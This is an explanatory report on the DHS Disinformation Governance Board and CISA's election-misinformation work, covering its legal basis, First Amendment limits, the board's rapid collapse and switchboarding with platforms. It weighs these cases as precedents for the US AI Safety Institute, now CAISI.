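# The DHS Disinformation Governance Board and CISA's disinformation work as precedents for AI institutes

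## What were these bodies, and what is being compared?

The Disinformation Governance Board was a committee inside the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department announced it in April 2022 to coordinate its work against false information, paused it three weeks later, and abolished it that August. Critics had charged that the board would censor lawful speech, either directly or through private companies. They also accused another part of DHS of censorship, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had worked with election officials and social media companies on false claims about voting. In 2025 the department removed the CISA staff who did that work. Some members of Congress have since made the same accusation against the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. How useful the DHS cases are for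 predicting what will happen to such an institute depends partly on how similar the bodies were, and they differed a good deal in legal basis, size and task.

### The bodies

Congress created DHS in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, by merging all or part of 22 agencies. It has more than 200,000 employees, whose work ranges from border control to disaster relief.

CISA is one of DHS's younger parts. Both chambers of Congress passed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act unanimously, and President Trump signed it on November 16, 2018. The act turned an existing DHS directorate into a standalone agency to protect federal networks and help defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids and financial networks, against physical and cyber threats. Before the cuts of 2025, it had a little over 3,000 employees and a budget of about $3 billion a year. CISA began working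 on false information through its role in elections, because the Obama administration had designated election systems as critical infrastructure after the 2016 vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* covers much of this history. The committee's Republican majority, which produced the report, was hostile to CISA, but nobody disputes the dates or the text of the statute.

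The board had a weaker legal basis because no act of Congress established it. Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators who obtained internal DHS papers from whistleblowers, published its charter and the memos that led to it. In September 2021 Robert Silvers, the department's under secretary for policy, and Samantha Vinograd, a counselor to the secretary, gave Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas three options. DHS could let each of its agencies keep handling disinformation alone, set up a board to write common rules and safeguards for them, or appoint a coordinator who would also bring their operations together. They recommended the board, and Mayorkas chose it. The charter, dated February 24, 2022, took effect when Mayorkas signed it. He could end the board just as easily, and did so on August 24, according to CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation board months after its efforts were paused*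 (2022).

The board was also small. The department's policy office and its lawyers co-chaired it, nine other DHS components (including CISA) held seats, and an executive director worked with a secretariat of borrowed staff. The full board had to meet only once a quarter. PolitiFact reported at the time that DHS publicly described it as a "working group", while Grassley and Hawley called it a central hub and gatekeeper. The charter partly supports both descriptions. The components kept charge of operations, and the board had no authority over anyone outside DHS. But members had to make sure that their components followed the board's decisions, and components were supposed to bring it their funding proposals before submitting them. The board was also to be the department's point of contact with private companies on false information. Silvers and Vinograd's memo had proposed a board with no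 part in coordinating operations, so the charter expanded its role.

The AI institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce rather than DHS. NIST dates from 1901 and produces measurements, technical standards and guidance that companies mostly adopt by choice. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* put NIST's staff at about 3,400 and its budget at just over $1.6 billion a year. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. Britain set one up at about the same time as the United States.

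The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) dates from November 1, 2023. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it the tasks of developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and of providing places to test for emerging risks. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds mitigating algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment of groups of people by automated systems. Like the board, AISI began without a statute of its own. President Biden directed NIST to create it to support duties that his executive order on AI had assigned to the Commerce Department. VentureBeat reported that it was unclear where the institute's money would come from when the department named its first two leaders in February 2024. By April, NIST listed seven people in AISI's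 leadership. Since June 2025 the institute has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The terms

DHS staff grouped the material they worried about under the initials MDM, for misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. CISA's *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation* defines misinformation as false information spread by someone who means no harm, such as a voter who misremembers the date of an election and passes the wrong one to friends. Disinformation is a falsehood made up to mislead, harm or manipulate, as when a campaign worker posts the wrong date to keep the other side's voters at home. Malinformation takes something true out of context to mislead or do harm. CISA's example is a video edited to remove important context.

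These definitions are hard to apply. The same false sentence can be misinformation from one account and disinformation from another, and an official reading it usually cannot tell which. Tracking malinformation is more awkward still, because it means tracking statements with a basis in fact. DHS officials did not always distinguish between the terms. Silvers and Vinograd used "disinformation" for all three in their memo, and a footnote describes all three as false information, although malinformation need not be false under CISA's definition.

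Content moderation is a company's decisions to remove, label, demote or refuse content. A social network moderates content when it attaches a warning to a post claiming that a vote count was rigged. An AI company moderates content too when it trains its chatbot to refuse requests for fake ballot instructions.

A content duty, by contrast, requires a public body to judge which lawful statements, by people or by AI models, are false or harmful. One of CAISI's assignments can be read as a content duty. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, lists among the center's tasks the evaluation of "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems. If testers ask a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan and mark some of its answers as propaganda, they are judging statements that an American could lawfully make. Testing whether the same chatbot can help someone build a chemical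 weapon is different, because it measures what a model can do and doesn't require anyone to decide whose opinion is correct.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government but not private companies. A platform can therefore delete a post because it is false without violating the Constitution, though an official who forces the platform to delete it may well be violating it.

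Falsehood by itself does not change this. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. As the Congressional Research Service's *False Speech and the First Amendment* (2022) explains, four justices applied strict scrutiny, which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Two more reached the same result using a less strict test, and suggested that a law might survive if it narrowly targeted lies likely to cause specific harm. The government can still punish some false speech, including defamation, fraud, perjury and false statements about who is eligible to vote. Courts are wary of penalties for other false speech because people who fear being punished for an error may also keep quiet about things that are true.

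An agency that calls a claim misinformation has therefore not shown that the claim is unlawful. In March 2026, the federal government settled *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over pressure on social media companies, by consent decree (a settlement that a court approves and can enforce). In the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, both sides agreed that such labels do not remove speech's constitutional protection, whoever applies them.

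Officials may state the government's view, criticize what others say and try to persuade a company to change its mind, but they may not threaten it. Government pressure on private companies to restrict speech, without a legal order, is usually called jawboning. One example is the Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. According to the complaint of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and indicated that the state would care less about unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The case had not reached trial, so the justices assumed the allegations were true. They held unanimously that such conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment.

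A body can coerce without the power to punish. The justices in *Vullo* relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a state commission that blacklisted publications. The commission could not impose penalties itself, but the company that received its notices reasonably took them as threats. Courts therefore look at what authority the official has, how the official expressed the message and how the company reacted.

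The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* uses "jawboning" as a synonym for coercion. Others use it more loosely, for requests and complaints that carry no threat. Much of the argument about CISA concerns these milder contacts, such as "switchboarding", its practice of forwarding election officials' reports of suspect posts to the platforms that hosted them. The 2026 decree leaves agencies free to give platforms information to use as they wish, and to say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as the agencies do not threaten punishment.

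### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2018 | President Trump signs the act that creates CISA |
| 2020 | CISA forwards reports of suspect election posts to platforms |
| September 29, 2021 | Mayorkas directs DHS leaders to set up a governance board |
| February 24, 2022 | Date of the Disinformation Governance Board's charter |
| April 27, 2022 | Mayorkas announces the board at a House hearing |
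| May 5, 2022 | Missouri and Louisiana file the suit that becomes *Missouri v. Biden* |
| May 18, 2022 | DHS pauses the board, and its executive director, Nina Jankowicz, resigns |
| August 24, 2022 | Mayorkas terminates the board |
| July 4, 2023 | A federal judge in Louisiana issues a preliminary injunction in *Missouri v. Biden* |
| November 1, 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute |
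| May 30, 2024 | The Supreme Court decides *NRA v. Vullo* |
| June 26, 2024 | The Supreme Court reverses the injunction for lack of standing |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against "federal censorship" |
| February 2025 | DHS puts CISA staff who worked on false information on leave |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI institute CAISI |
| Autumn 2025 | The Senate Commerce Committee's majority publishes its report on CISA |
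| March 25, 2026 | The Louisiana judge approves the consent decree |

### What would make one body a precedent for another

"Precedent" here means a loose comparison rather than a ruling that binds later courts. The comparison can involve three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The comparison may mean that the bodies shared features that plausibly exposed the DHS efforts to attack. These may include a legal basis that one official can withdraw, a duty concerning content, regular contact with the companies whose moderation is in dispute, and a public description too vague to reassure people. Readers can largely determine whether an AI institute has these features from statutes, charters and task lists.

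The comparison may instead mean that the bodies faced the same line of attack. They need not be similar for this to be true, since critics can accuse an office of censorship even if it has never dealt with speech. There is direct evidence that the attack carried over to CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee majority told Congress to bear CISA's history in mind when considering new AI agencies, and asked for guardrails to keep CAISI, by name, from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing so-called harms." This recommendation is good evidence of what CAISI's critics feared in 2025, but little evidence of anything CAISI had done.

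The hardest claim to establish is that an AI institute met a similar outcome for similar reasons, losing staff, money, its mandate or its name because of the censorship charge. Timing alone cannot establish this. AISI was renamed a few months after a new president revoked the executive order it was set up to serve, and a new administration may reshape such an office for reasons unrelated to speech. Even the DHS cases may not share a cause. The board fell within weeks of its announcement, under the administration that created it, whereas the CISA staff lost their posts only after a new administration took office.

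## Why was the Disinformation Governance Board paused three weeks after it was announced?

A senior DHS official told ProPublica that the board had become a distraction from more important work, which explains why the department paused it. Accounts differ on how a small committee became such a distraction within three weeks. Mayorkas blamed a poor launch, the board's defenders blamed a campaign of false claims, and many critics thought that no part of the government should have such a job. There is some evidence for all three.

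### From charter to pause

The public first heard of the board two months after DHS chartered it. Nina Jankowicz had been its executive director since March 2, 2022. She had studied Russian disinformation and advised Ukraine's foreign ministry, and she came to DHS from the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan research institute in Washington.

Mayorkas revealed the board on April 27 at a House hearing on the department's budget, where Democrat Lauren Underwood had called disinformation a huge threat to homeland security. HSToday's *DHS Standing Up Disinformation Governance Board Led by Information Warfare Expert* described the board's focus that day as irregular migration and Russia. In an April 29 letter published by the House Intelligence Committee (2022), however, Republicans Mike Turner and John Katko wrote that Mayorkas had described a board to combat disinformation before the November midterm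 elections.

DHS was slow to clear this up. Bloomberg Government reported that the department made no formal announcement until it issued a fact sheet on May 2. Even after that, Seitz and Merchant (2022) found little credible information about the board and thought the lack of information had made it an instant target (*DHS disinformation board's work, plans remain a mystery*).

Mayorkas tried to repair the damage. He admitted on *Fox News Sunday* on May 1 that the administration could have explained the board better (Chasmar, 2022), and conceded at a Senate hearing on May 4 that the rollout had not gone as well as DHS had hoped. In the fact sheet, DHS (2022) acknowledged "confusion" about the board, promised Congress quarterly reports on its activities, and said Mayorkas would ask the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a bipartisan panel of outside advisers, how the department should handle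 disinformation while protecting free speech.

These steps did not prevent the pause. On May 17, after Jankowicz had drafted a resignation letter, DHS officials offered her a post as a policy adviser while they reviewed the board's future. The next day they announced the pause, and she resigned. This sequence comes from the complaint in her later lawsuit against Fox News, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware summarized it in *Nina Jankowicz v. Fox News Network, LLC*.

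### What the board was for, on paper and in public

DHS's fact sheet described the board as an internal working group without operational authority, meant to protect free speech, privacy and civil rights in the department's existing work. Much of this was true. Under its charter, the board would first review existing policies, including whether they complied with the Constitution and how DHS staff dealt with companies, nonprofits and universities. It would then write guidance on those subjects and on contracts and grants. The department's privacy and civil rights offices both had seats on the board, and DHS told Senator Hawley that it had consulted them before creating it.

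But the fact sheet barely described the board's role inside DHS. Under the charter, the board would guide the department's efforts to identify false or misleading information, assess the risk it posed, respond to it and help the public resist it. DHS components had to follow the board's decisions, which could pass by majority vote, though a member who objected could take the dispute to the secretary. The fact sheet mentioned coordination only with other agencies and outside groups, and did not mention binding decisions.

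The examples in the fact sheet were also less controversial than those in the internal papers. DHS told the public about smugglers who lie to migrants and about false reports on drinking water after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Silvers and Vinograd's 2021 memo began with conspiracy theories about elections, then turned to COVID-19 vaccines and the effectiveness of masks. Americans were arguing about all of the memo's subjects, largely along party lines.

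In the memo, Silvers and Vinograd did set limits, writing that DHS should not try to be an all-purpose arbiter of truth, should respond only where it had expertise and there were "clear, objective facts", and should keep politics out of its choice of topics. Grassley and Hawley asked how DHS would decide which facts were clear, and who would make sure officials did not decide based on their own politics. There is no good answer in the memo, which gives medical evidence about COVID as an example of clear facts, although that evidence was changing during the pandemic.

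The senators' papers also include what appears to be an earlier draft of the charter. In the draft, the board was *a* point of contact for outsiders, in addition to each component's existing contacts. In the final version, it was *the* department's point of contact. The draft also included a promise, missing from the final charter, that the work would be "speaker-agnostic", meaning that DHS would look at what people were saying rather than who was saying it. The papers contain no explanation for either change, but both made the board easier to attack.

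It is hard to trace how DHS decided what to tell the public. In response to a freedom-of-information request, DHS (2023) released the charter but withheld the contents of a draft fact sheet and of a set of "tough questions" for a House hearing.

### The planned meeting with Twitter

The leaked paper most awkward for DHS was a set of briefing notes for Silvers, who was to meet Nick Pickles, Twitter's head of policy, and Yoel Roth, who ran its site integrity team, on April 28, the day after Mayorkas revealed the board. Jankowicz was responsible for the notes, which mention that both men knew her. Whistleblowers told the senators that DHS may have hired her for her Twitter contacts.

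According to the notes, Silvers was to introduce the board as the body coordinating DHS's outreach to industry on false information. He was to invite Twitter to join "analytic exchanges" on domestic violent extremism and irregular migration, and ask what data the company would find useful. The notes contain no request to remove or label any post. But they are an unfinished draft, which lists the meeting's length as "XX minutes", and Grassley and Hawley could not establish whether the meeting took place.

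DHS went further in a February 2022 planning document on Ukraine, where it wrote that it could give technology companies information "enabling them to remove content at their discretion" under the companies' own rules. So the senators were right that DHS had considered helping platforms take posts down. They also raised the larger possibility that DHS was seeking a part in "censorship", which depends on whether a company's voluntary removal of a post counts as censorship when the government supplied the information. The notes and the planning document do not show any threat to a company that refused.

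Hawley had asked in April whether DHS consulted social media companies when it created the board. DHS replied that it had not discussed the board's creation with any outside entity before the announcement. This could be true even if the Twitter meeting went ahead, because DHS had planned to present the board to Twitter a day after the announcement. But the answer was narrow, covering only the time before the board was made public.

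### Who objected, and why

Republicans objected first and in the largest numbers. Hawley wrote on April 28 that the board was almost certainly unconstitutional because the First Amendment protects political speech, including disputes over immigration, lockdowns and foreign policy. He also suspected that DHS had announced the board in response to Elon Musk's deal to buy Twitter. DHS pointed out that Mayorkas had signed the charter in February, before the deal, so the deal was not why DHS created the board.

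Other Republicans doubted that officials could judge the truth fairly. In a letter published by the House Oversight Committee (2022), they accused the administration of spreading false claims itself, such as the claim that Border Patrol agents had whipped Haitian migrants. Mike Gallagher and Scott Franklin, with more than 170 House colleagues, argued that such a vague project would distract DHS from its main work and could damage its nonpartisan reputation, as WisPolitics reported. On May 5 the attorneys general of twenty states told Mayorkas to disband the board. In their letter, Virginia's attorney general, Miyares (2022), compared it to the Ministry of Truth, the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*. Missouri and Louisiana sued the administration the same day. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to deny the board federal money, with 18 co-sponsors according to The Daily Wire.

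Civil liberties groups also objected, and their objections are harder to dismiss as party politics. Protect Democracy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote to Mayorkas on May 3. In July, after news that his advisers wanted to drop the board, Protect Democracy (2022) announced that all three groups agreed, for the reasons in their letter. Jameel Jaffer, the Knight Institute's director, wrote on the day of the pause that there were "very good reasons" to criticize the plan and that not all its critics were right-wing or acting in bad faith, a remark quoted by NTD, a conservative outlet. Herbert Lin, who studies disinformation at Stanford, worried about any government involvement in the field. In CISAC's *DHS plans to overhaul disinformation efforts to 'increase trust with the public'*, he doubted that anyone could design a mechanism safe from tampering.

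Some of the criticism came from the left. In *The Nation*, Lev Golinkin objected to Jankowicz's past association with StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organization that he accused of defending violent far-right groups. Fairness & Accuracy in Reporting, a progressive media watchdog, complained that news coverage had ignored both the board's left-wing critics and DHS's record of abuses against immigrants, Muslims and protesters.

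The administration answered that the board would restrain work already under way. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the board built on efforts begun under President Trump. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *4 outstanding questions the federal government needs to answer* quotes Mayorkas as finding it "quite disconcerting" that this earlier work had lacked guardrails. This was a reasonable case for a board, but making it meant admitting that DHS had worked on disinformation for years without common rules to protect speech.

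### The attacks on Jankowicz

ProPublica found that Jack Posobiec, a right-wing media influencer, was attacking the board on Twitter within hours of the first news. Advance Democracy, a nonprofit that researches the media, found that about 70 percent of Fox News's one-hour segments mentioned the board over the next week. Much of the campaign was about Jankowicz personally. The *New York Post* put her on its cover under the headline "Big Sister Is Watching You", and she received death threats and many degrading comments.

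Some of what Jankowicz's critics reported was accurate. In 2016 she tweeted a since-discredited claim that Donald Trump had a secret server for contact with a Russian bank. In 2020 she said that people should view a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter as a "Trump campaign product". News organizations later verified some of the laptop's contents, and Jankowicz says that critics took her remarks out of context. She had also praised a podcast by Christopher Steele, who compiled a dossier of largely discredited allegations about Trump and Russia, and said that she shuddered to think of "free speech absolutists" taking over more platforms. Critics could fairly ask whether someone with this record could persuade Republicans that she was neutral. DHS officials either did not foresee the question or thought her expertise mattered more.

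Other claims were false or badly distorted. Fox hosts and guests said repeatedly that Jankowicz wanted verified Twitter users to be able to edit other people's posts. Their evidence was a 2021 video in which she discussed Birdwatch, a Twitter pilot program now called Community Notes. She compared it to editing Wikipedia, but she was talking about adding context to tweets, not changing their words. She also said she preferred this to removing content and doubted that it would work everywhere. One Fox host's suggestion that people might go to jail under her was also baseless, because the board had no power to punish anyone.

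Jankowicz sued Fox for defamation in 2023. Judge Colm Connolly dismissed the case on July 22, 2024 (Associated Press, *Defamation suit against Fox News by head of dismantled disinformation board tossed*, 2024). A unanimous federal appeals panel upheld the dismissal on September 12, 2025, in an opinion by Judge L. Felipe Restrepo.

To win her defamation suit against Fox under New York law, Jankowicz had to show a false statement of fact about herself. In *Nina Jankowicz v. Fox News Network LLC*, Restrepo (2025) explained that criticism of the board was not a statement about her merely because Fox had shown her picture. Claims that she would censor people were opinion, because "censorship" is too vague for a court to call true or false. The panel found two other claims substantially true, meaning their gist was right despite minor inaccuracies. The claim that DHS had fired her met this standard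 because the pause had abolished her job, and the claim that she wanted verified users to edit tweets met it because she had expressed approval of Twitter's Birdwatch.

Connolly had been much harder on the board, concluding from the charter that its aim was "fairly characterized as a form of censorship". He reasoned that many Americans would see an official label of misinformation on their speech as an attempt to discourage it, particularly when the body applying the label also worked with private companies. This is a serious argument about the mandate, though Connolly also described the board as formed to examine "citizens' speech", a phrase that is not in the charter. Restrepo's panel relied on the vagueness of the word instead.

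The case ended without a trial, and neither court found that the board had suppressed anyone's speech. The rulings mainly show how strongly the law protects verbal attacks on public officials. A plaintiff can lose even when viewers were misled about what she had said.

### The review and the end of the board

On the day of the pause, Mayorkas told the advisory council to form a subcommittee on disinformation, with recommendations due by August 1, according to Defense Daily. Michael Chertoff, homeland security secretary under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton, led the subcommittee. DHS had proposed both for a review in its May 2 fact sheet, when it still hoped to keep the board.

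The subcommittee reported in July that there was "no need for a separate Disinformation Governance Board". The full council adopted its final report on August 24 (Bloomberg Government, *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*), in a vote The Washington Times (2022) described as unanimous. Mayorkas terminated the board and rescinded its charter within hours.

The council considered the DHS components' work against disinformation critical to their missions and wanted it to continue. Chertoff also wanted better technology for detecting falsehoods that interfered with the department's jobs. But he and Gorelick opposed having the department police disinformation in general. Chertoff said DHS officials "don't have a red pencil to correct everything in the world that's not true." Silvers and Vinograd had proposed much the same limit a year earlier.

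Two weeks before the board ended, the DHS Office of Inspector General published *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022), in which Inspector General Joseph Cuffari called for a single strategy across the department. He addressed the report to Silvers, who had recommended the board partly because each component was working under its own rules, a problem that ending the board did not solve.

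### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The bad launch explains much of why the board was paused so quickly. DHS offered no written account of the board for five days, so people guessed at what it was, and Mayorkas accepted some of the blame. But the response to later disclosures suggests that confusion was not the main problem. The attorneys general demanded the board's end three days after the fact sheet came out, and the charter that Grassley and Hawley released in June gave opponents better arguments than they had had in April. A careful launch would probably have given the board more time, but it probably would not have won over many of these opponents.

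The timing also supports the view that a campaign of misrepresentation brought the board down. The attacks began within hours, before anyone outside DHS could have known much about the board, and some of the most widely repeated claims were wrong. Taylor Lorenz argued in *The Washington Post* on the day of the pause that the board had fallen to a textbook disinformation campaign, though she also faulted DHS for failing to answer its critics or defend Jankowicz. This account cannot explain why groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had no reason to promote a Fox News story, also opposed the board. Critics who said that the board would deal with social media companies were also right, and DHS had been vague about it.

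The remaining explanation is the board's mandate. Some opposition to this kind of work came before the board was public. In February 2022, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Mayorkas that a DHS alert on false claims of election fraud came close to treating disagreement with the administration as terrorism. The mandate is also the only one of the three explanations that accounts for the opposition of civil liberties groups, which lasted into July. But DHS components had been countering false information for nearly ten years, under presidents of both parties, without a comparable uproar, so the subject alone was not enough to cause one. The board put this scattered and mostly obscure work under one name, with one person in charge, which made it much easier to oppose.

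Most likely, the board's mandate made lasting opposition inevitable, and the poor launch and the false claims brought on the crisis within days. The board was also easy to give up, since DHS's components could carry on without it. No court had ruled against the board, and Congress had not cut off its funding. Ending it did not require a change of government, since Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout.

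### What DHS dropped afterwards

The pause did not satisfy the board's opponents, and it also affected other disinformation work at DHS. ProPublica reviewed material showing that one DHS office told its staff in May to put work on "sensitive" topics, including disinformation, on "immediate hold". The department broke off contract talks with Moonshot, a firm that monitors online threats. Three people familiar with the matter said the department also froze millions of dollars for disinformation research at two universities and the Rand Corporation. Jankowicz told ProPublica that DHS had "paused all the work on disinformation, not just the board". A DHS spokesperson denied any retreat and said the work continued in several parts of the department.

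The evidence for a retreat is good but uneven. ProPublica also counted six nationwide warnings about domestic terrorism fueled by disinformation in the administration's first 13 months, and only one in the next eight. But the quieter period began around February 2022, two months before the board became public, so the backlash can't account for all of it. The hold order and the frozen contracts are stronger evidence because they came after the uproar and people inside the department described them.

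The clearest loss may have been a project to protect election officials. In early 2022 CISA was discussing a plan for a federally funded nonprofit to help election workers keep their home addresses and other personal details off the internet. The nonprofit would also have monitored social media for serious threats against the workers and warned them. In August, election officials from Colorado and Florida wrote to Mayorkas asking for help, and weeks later DHS scrapped the project.

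In *DHS rejects plan to protect election officials from harassment as midterms loom*, Lyngaas reported that CISA had turned down the multimillion-dollar proposal while some officials worried that others would see their disinformation work as partisan. One source told him that DHS "got very spooked" after the board's failure. This account rests on anonymous sources, and an agency can have other reasons to reject an expensive plan. If the sources are right, though, the fear of being accused of censorship affected a project meant mainly for physical safety, where tasks such as hiding a clerk's home address do not require judging whether a statement about an election is true.

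## What did CISA do about false information online?

CISA and the directorate it replaced had been working on false information for four years when Mayorkas announced the board. They also dealt regularly with social media companies, which the board had only planned to do. CISA and its critics agree on most of what happened, but they disagree about whether CISA was telling companies what to remove and whether Congress had ever authorized this work.

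### From foreign influence to all sources

Kirstjen Nielsen, President Trump's homeland security secretary, set up the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force in 2018, months before Congress created CISA. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the task force combined election security staff with staff from DHS's intelligence office to deal with disinformation about election infrastructure. By CISA's account, it began that year to alert platforms and law enforcement to false posts about voting.

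By 2020 the name of CISA's Countering Foreign Influence Task Force no longer described its work, because most of the false claims about that year's election came from Americans. Lawyers for Missouri and Louisiana questioned Brian Scully, who led the task force, under oath on January 12, 2023. The *Videotaped Deposition of Brian J. Scully* (2023) has become a main source on what CISA did day to day. In an exchange quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee majority, Scully confirmed that his staff passed reports to platforms without checking whether a post was foreign or domestic.

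In January 2021 CISA replaced the task force with an MDM team of 15 full- and part-time staff. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, later explained the agency wanted an approach that covered "both foreign and domestic bad actors." CISA also addressed a wider range of subjects. The team published a toolkit on COVID-19 disinformation, and the agency published material on false claims about 5G phone networks. One official told the inspector general's auditors that the team countered all types of disinformation so it could respond to current events.

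CISA forwarded posts to platforms during the 2020 campaign, when Trump appointees ran the agency, and stopped in the second year of Biden's term. These dates only partly support the Senate majority's accusation that the Biden administration turned CISA into "the Thought Police". CISA already normally disregarded whether false information came from abroad, and its 2021 reorganization made that practice official. The Biden administration mainly expanded the list of subjects.

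### One report, from Maryland to Twitter

In the best-documented example of switchboarding, an official at Maryland's State Board of Elections emailed Scully a few tweets about mail-in ballots, and Scully forwarded the email to Twitter. Twitter replied immediately that it would "escalate" the tweets, and later confirmed that it had "actioned" them for breaking its policies.

The Maryland official decided that the tweets were disinformation about voting in the state, and Scully decided to pass the complaint on. Twitter decided whether the tweets broke its rules and what to do about them. "Actioned" could mean that Twitter deleted the tweets, labeled them or penalized the accounts.

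Nobody disputes this sequence, and each side can cite part of Scully's testimony about such cases. He said the companies would decide what to do with a forwarded post "based on their policies." But he also acknowledged, in the committee's paraphrase, that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if nobody had brought them to their attention. CISA expected a company to apply its rules once it had the report. Forwarding therefore affected what stayed online, even though the company made the final decision. That Twitter was applying its own rule may not matter much to a person whose tweet disappeared, if Twitter looked at the tweet only because a federal official had sent it.

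CISA's emails to platforms included a disclaimer, which the inspector general reproduced in a footnote. In it, CISA said that it was passing on the information unedited, that it neither had nor sought the ability to remove posts, and that it made no recommendation about what to do with them. It also promised not to take "any action, favorable or unfavorable" toward a company because of the company's decision. This is good evidence that the emails did not contain threats, but it is not quite conclusive, because CISA could speak only for itself and warned in the same disclaimer that it might share the information with law enforcement or intelligence agencies.

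The total number of posts CISA forwarded is harder to establish. CISA kept a log but has not given it to the Senate committee. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office, which was suing the government, concluded from Scully's deposition that at least six CISA officials had worked in shifts, including nights and weekends, to report posts.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Much of the flagging in 2020 came from a nongovernmental group of researchers that CISA had helped to start. Four students were volunteering as interns at CISA, with funding from the Stanford Internet Observatory, when they noticed that local election offices had nobody to help them track false claims online. Scully and his colleagues discussed the gap with Stanford. The Stanford group presented its plan to CISA on July 9, 2020. On July 26, a hundred days before the election, it formed the Election Integrity Partnership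 with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Some of the interns later worked for the partnership.

The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) gives the fullest account of what the group did. About 120 analysts worked in shifts and opened a "ticket" for each suspect post or story. Junior analysts looked for an existing fact-check and judged how serious the case was, and senior analysts traced where the post or story came from and how far it had spread. Managers from the four organizations then decided whether to alert a platform. They were supposed to do so only when a post seemed to break the platform's published rules.

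The Partnership covered only claims about voting and election results, not attacks on a candidate's character. One ticket was about a Google ad that falsely claimed a Florida official had been caught running a voter fraud scheme. Another was about "Sharpiegate", the rumor that poll workers had made people vote with Sharpie pens to spoil their ballots. Of the 639 tickets within its scope, 72 percent involved claims that undermined the election results, and less than 1 percent had a foreign element.

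Analysts classed about half of the tickets as exaggerating a real issue and 17 percent as involving claims that nobody could verify. They found an outside fact-check for only 42 percent. Deciding that someone has exaggerated the importance of a few discarded ballots takes much more judgment than correcting a wrong polling date, and critics of the project had good reason to ask who was making those decisions.

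Platforms usually responded to the Partnership but often took no action on the posts it flagged. Facebook responded to 76 percent of the tickets that mentioned it and TikTok to 90 percent, with Twitter and Google in between. The companies removed, labeled or "soft blocked" 35 percent of the links that the Partnership shared with Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube. They took none of these steps on the rest, which is evidence that they were not following orders.

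By its own figures, the Partnership had opened 269 tickets by November 1 and 639 by November 19. Only 363 of the 639 went to any outside organization, in some cases just for information or to suggest a fact-check. These figures don't support the Senate majority's claim that the Partnership sent platforms more than 600 requests to remove content in the two months before the election.

The committee had better evidence that the Partnership influenced the companies' rules. The Partnership published a comparison of platforms' election policies in August 2020, and several companies then tightened theirs. The committee described this effect as pressure, while the Partnership described it as "tangible positive changes" resulting from its comparison.

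Republicans also thought the project was partisan. The Partnership found that the accounts that most often spread misleading stories belonged to partisan media outlets, influencers and political figures, including Trump and his family. Its chart of the outside groups it tagged in tickets includes the Democratic National Committee but no Republican organization. This doesn't prove bias, since false claims of a stolen election came mostly from Trump's side, but it made the Partnership's neutrality hard to defend to the people it was flagging.

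How far the Partnership was acting for CISA is in dispute. The Partnership says its managers, not CISA, chose what to send to platforms. But the two were closely connected. CISA introduced the researchers to the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that collected reports from election officials and received tens of millions of dollars a year in federal money, mostly from DHS. The center filed 16 percent of the Partnership's tickets. When a platform complained about duplicate reports, CISA discussed with the center and the Partnership how to manage them better.

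CISA stopped switchboarding in 2022, while the center and the Partnership continued. Scully testified that the work took up too much staff time. But House Republicans wrote that CISA had moved its "censorship operation" to a nonprofit after it was sued, and had thus implicitly admitted that the work was unconstitutional (quoted by ISEG, an institute at Wichita State University). The timing counts against this, because the Senate majority dates the end of switchboarding to early 2022 and the states did not sue until May. The center had also already been passing election officials' reports to platforms since 2020.

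### Meetings, a rumor page and plans that went nowhere

Beginning in 2018, CISA held regular meetings with technology companies, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the months before the 2022 election, they met weekly. Officials described trends in foreign and domestic threats, and the companies described changes to their moderation rules and misinformation they had found. Yoel Roth of Twitter testified that they also discussed hack-and-leak operations, in which attackers steal documents and publish them to influence public opinion. Google told Senate Commerce Committee staff that officials at these meetings generally did not raise individual posts.

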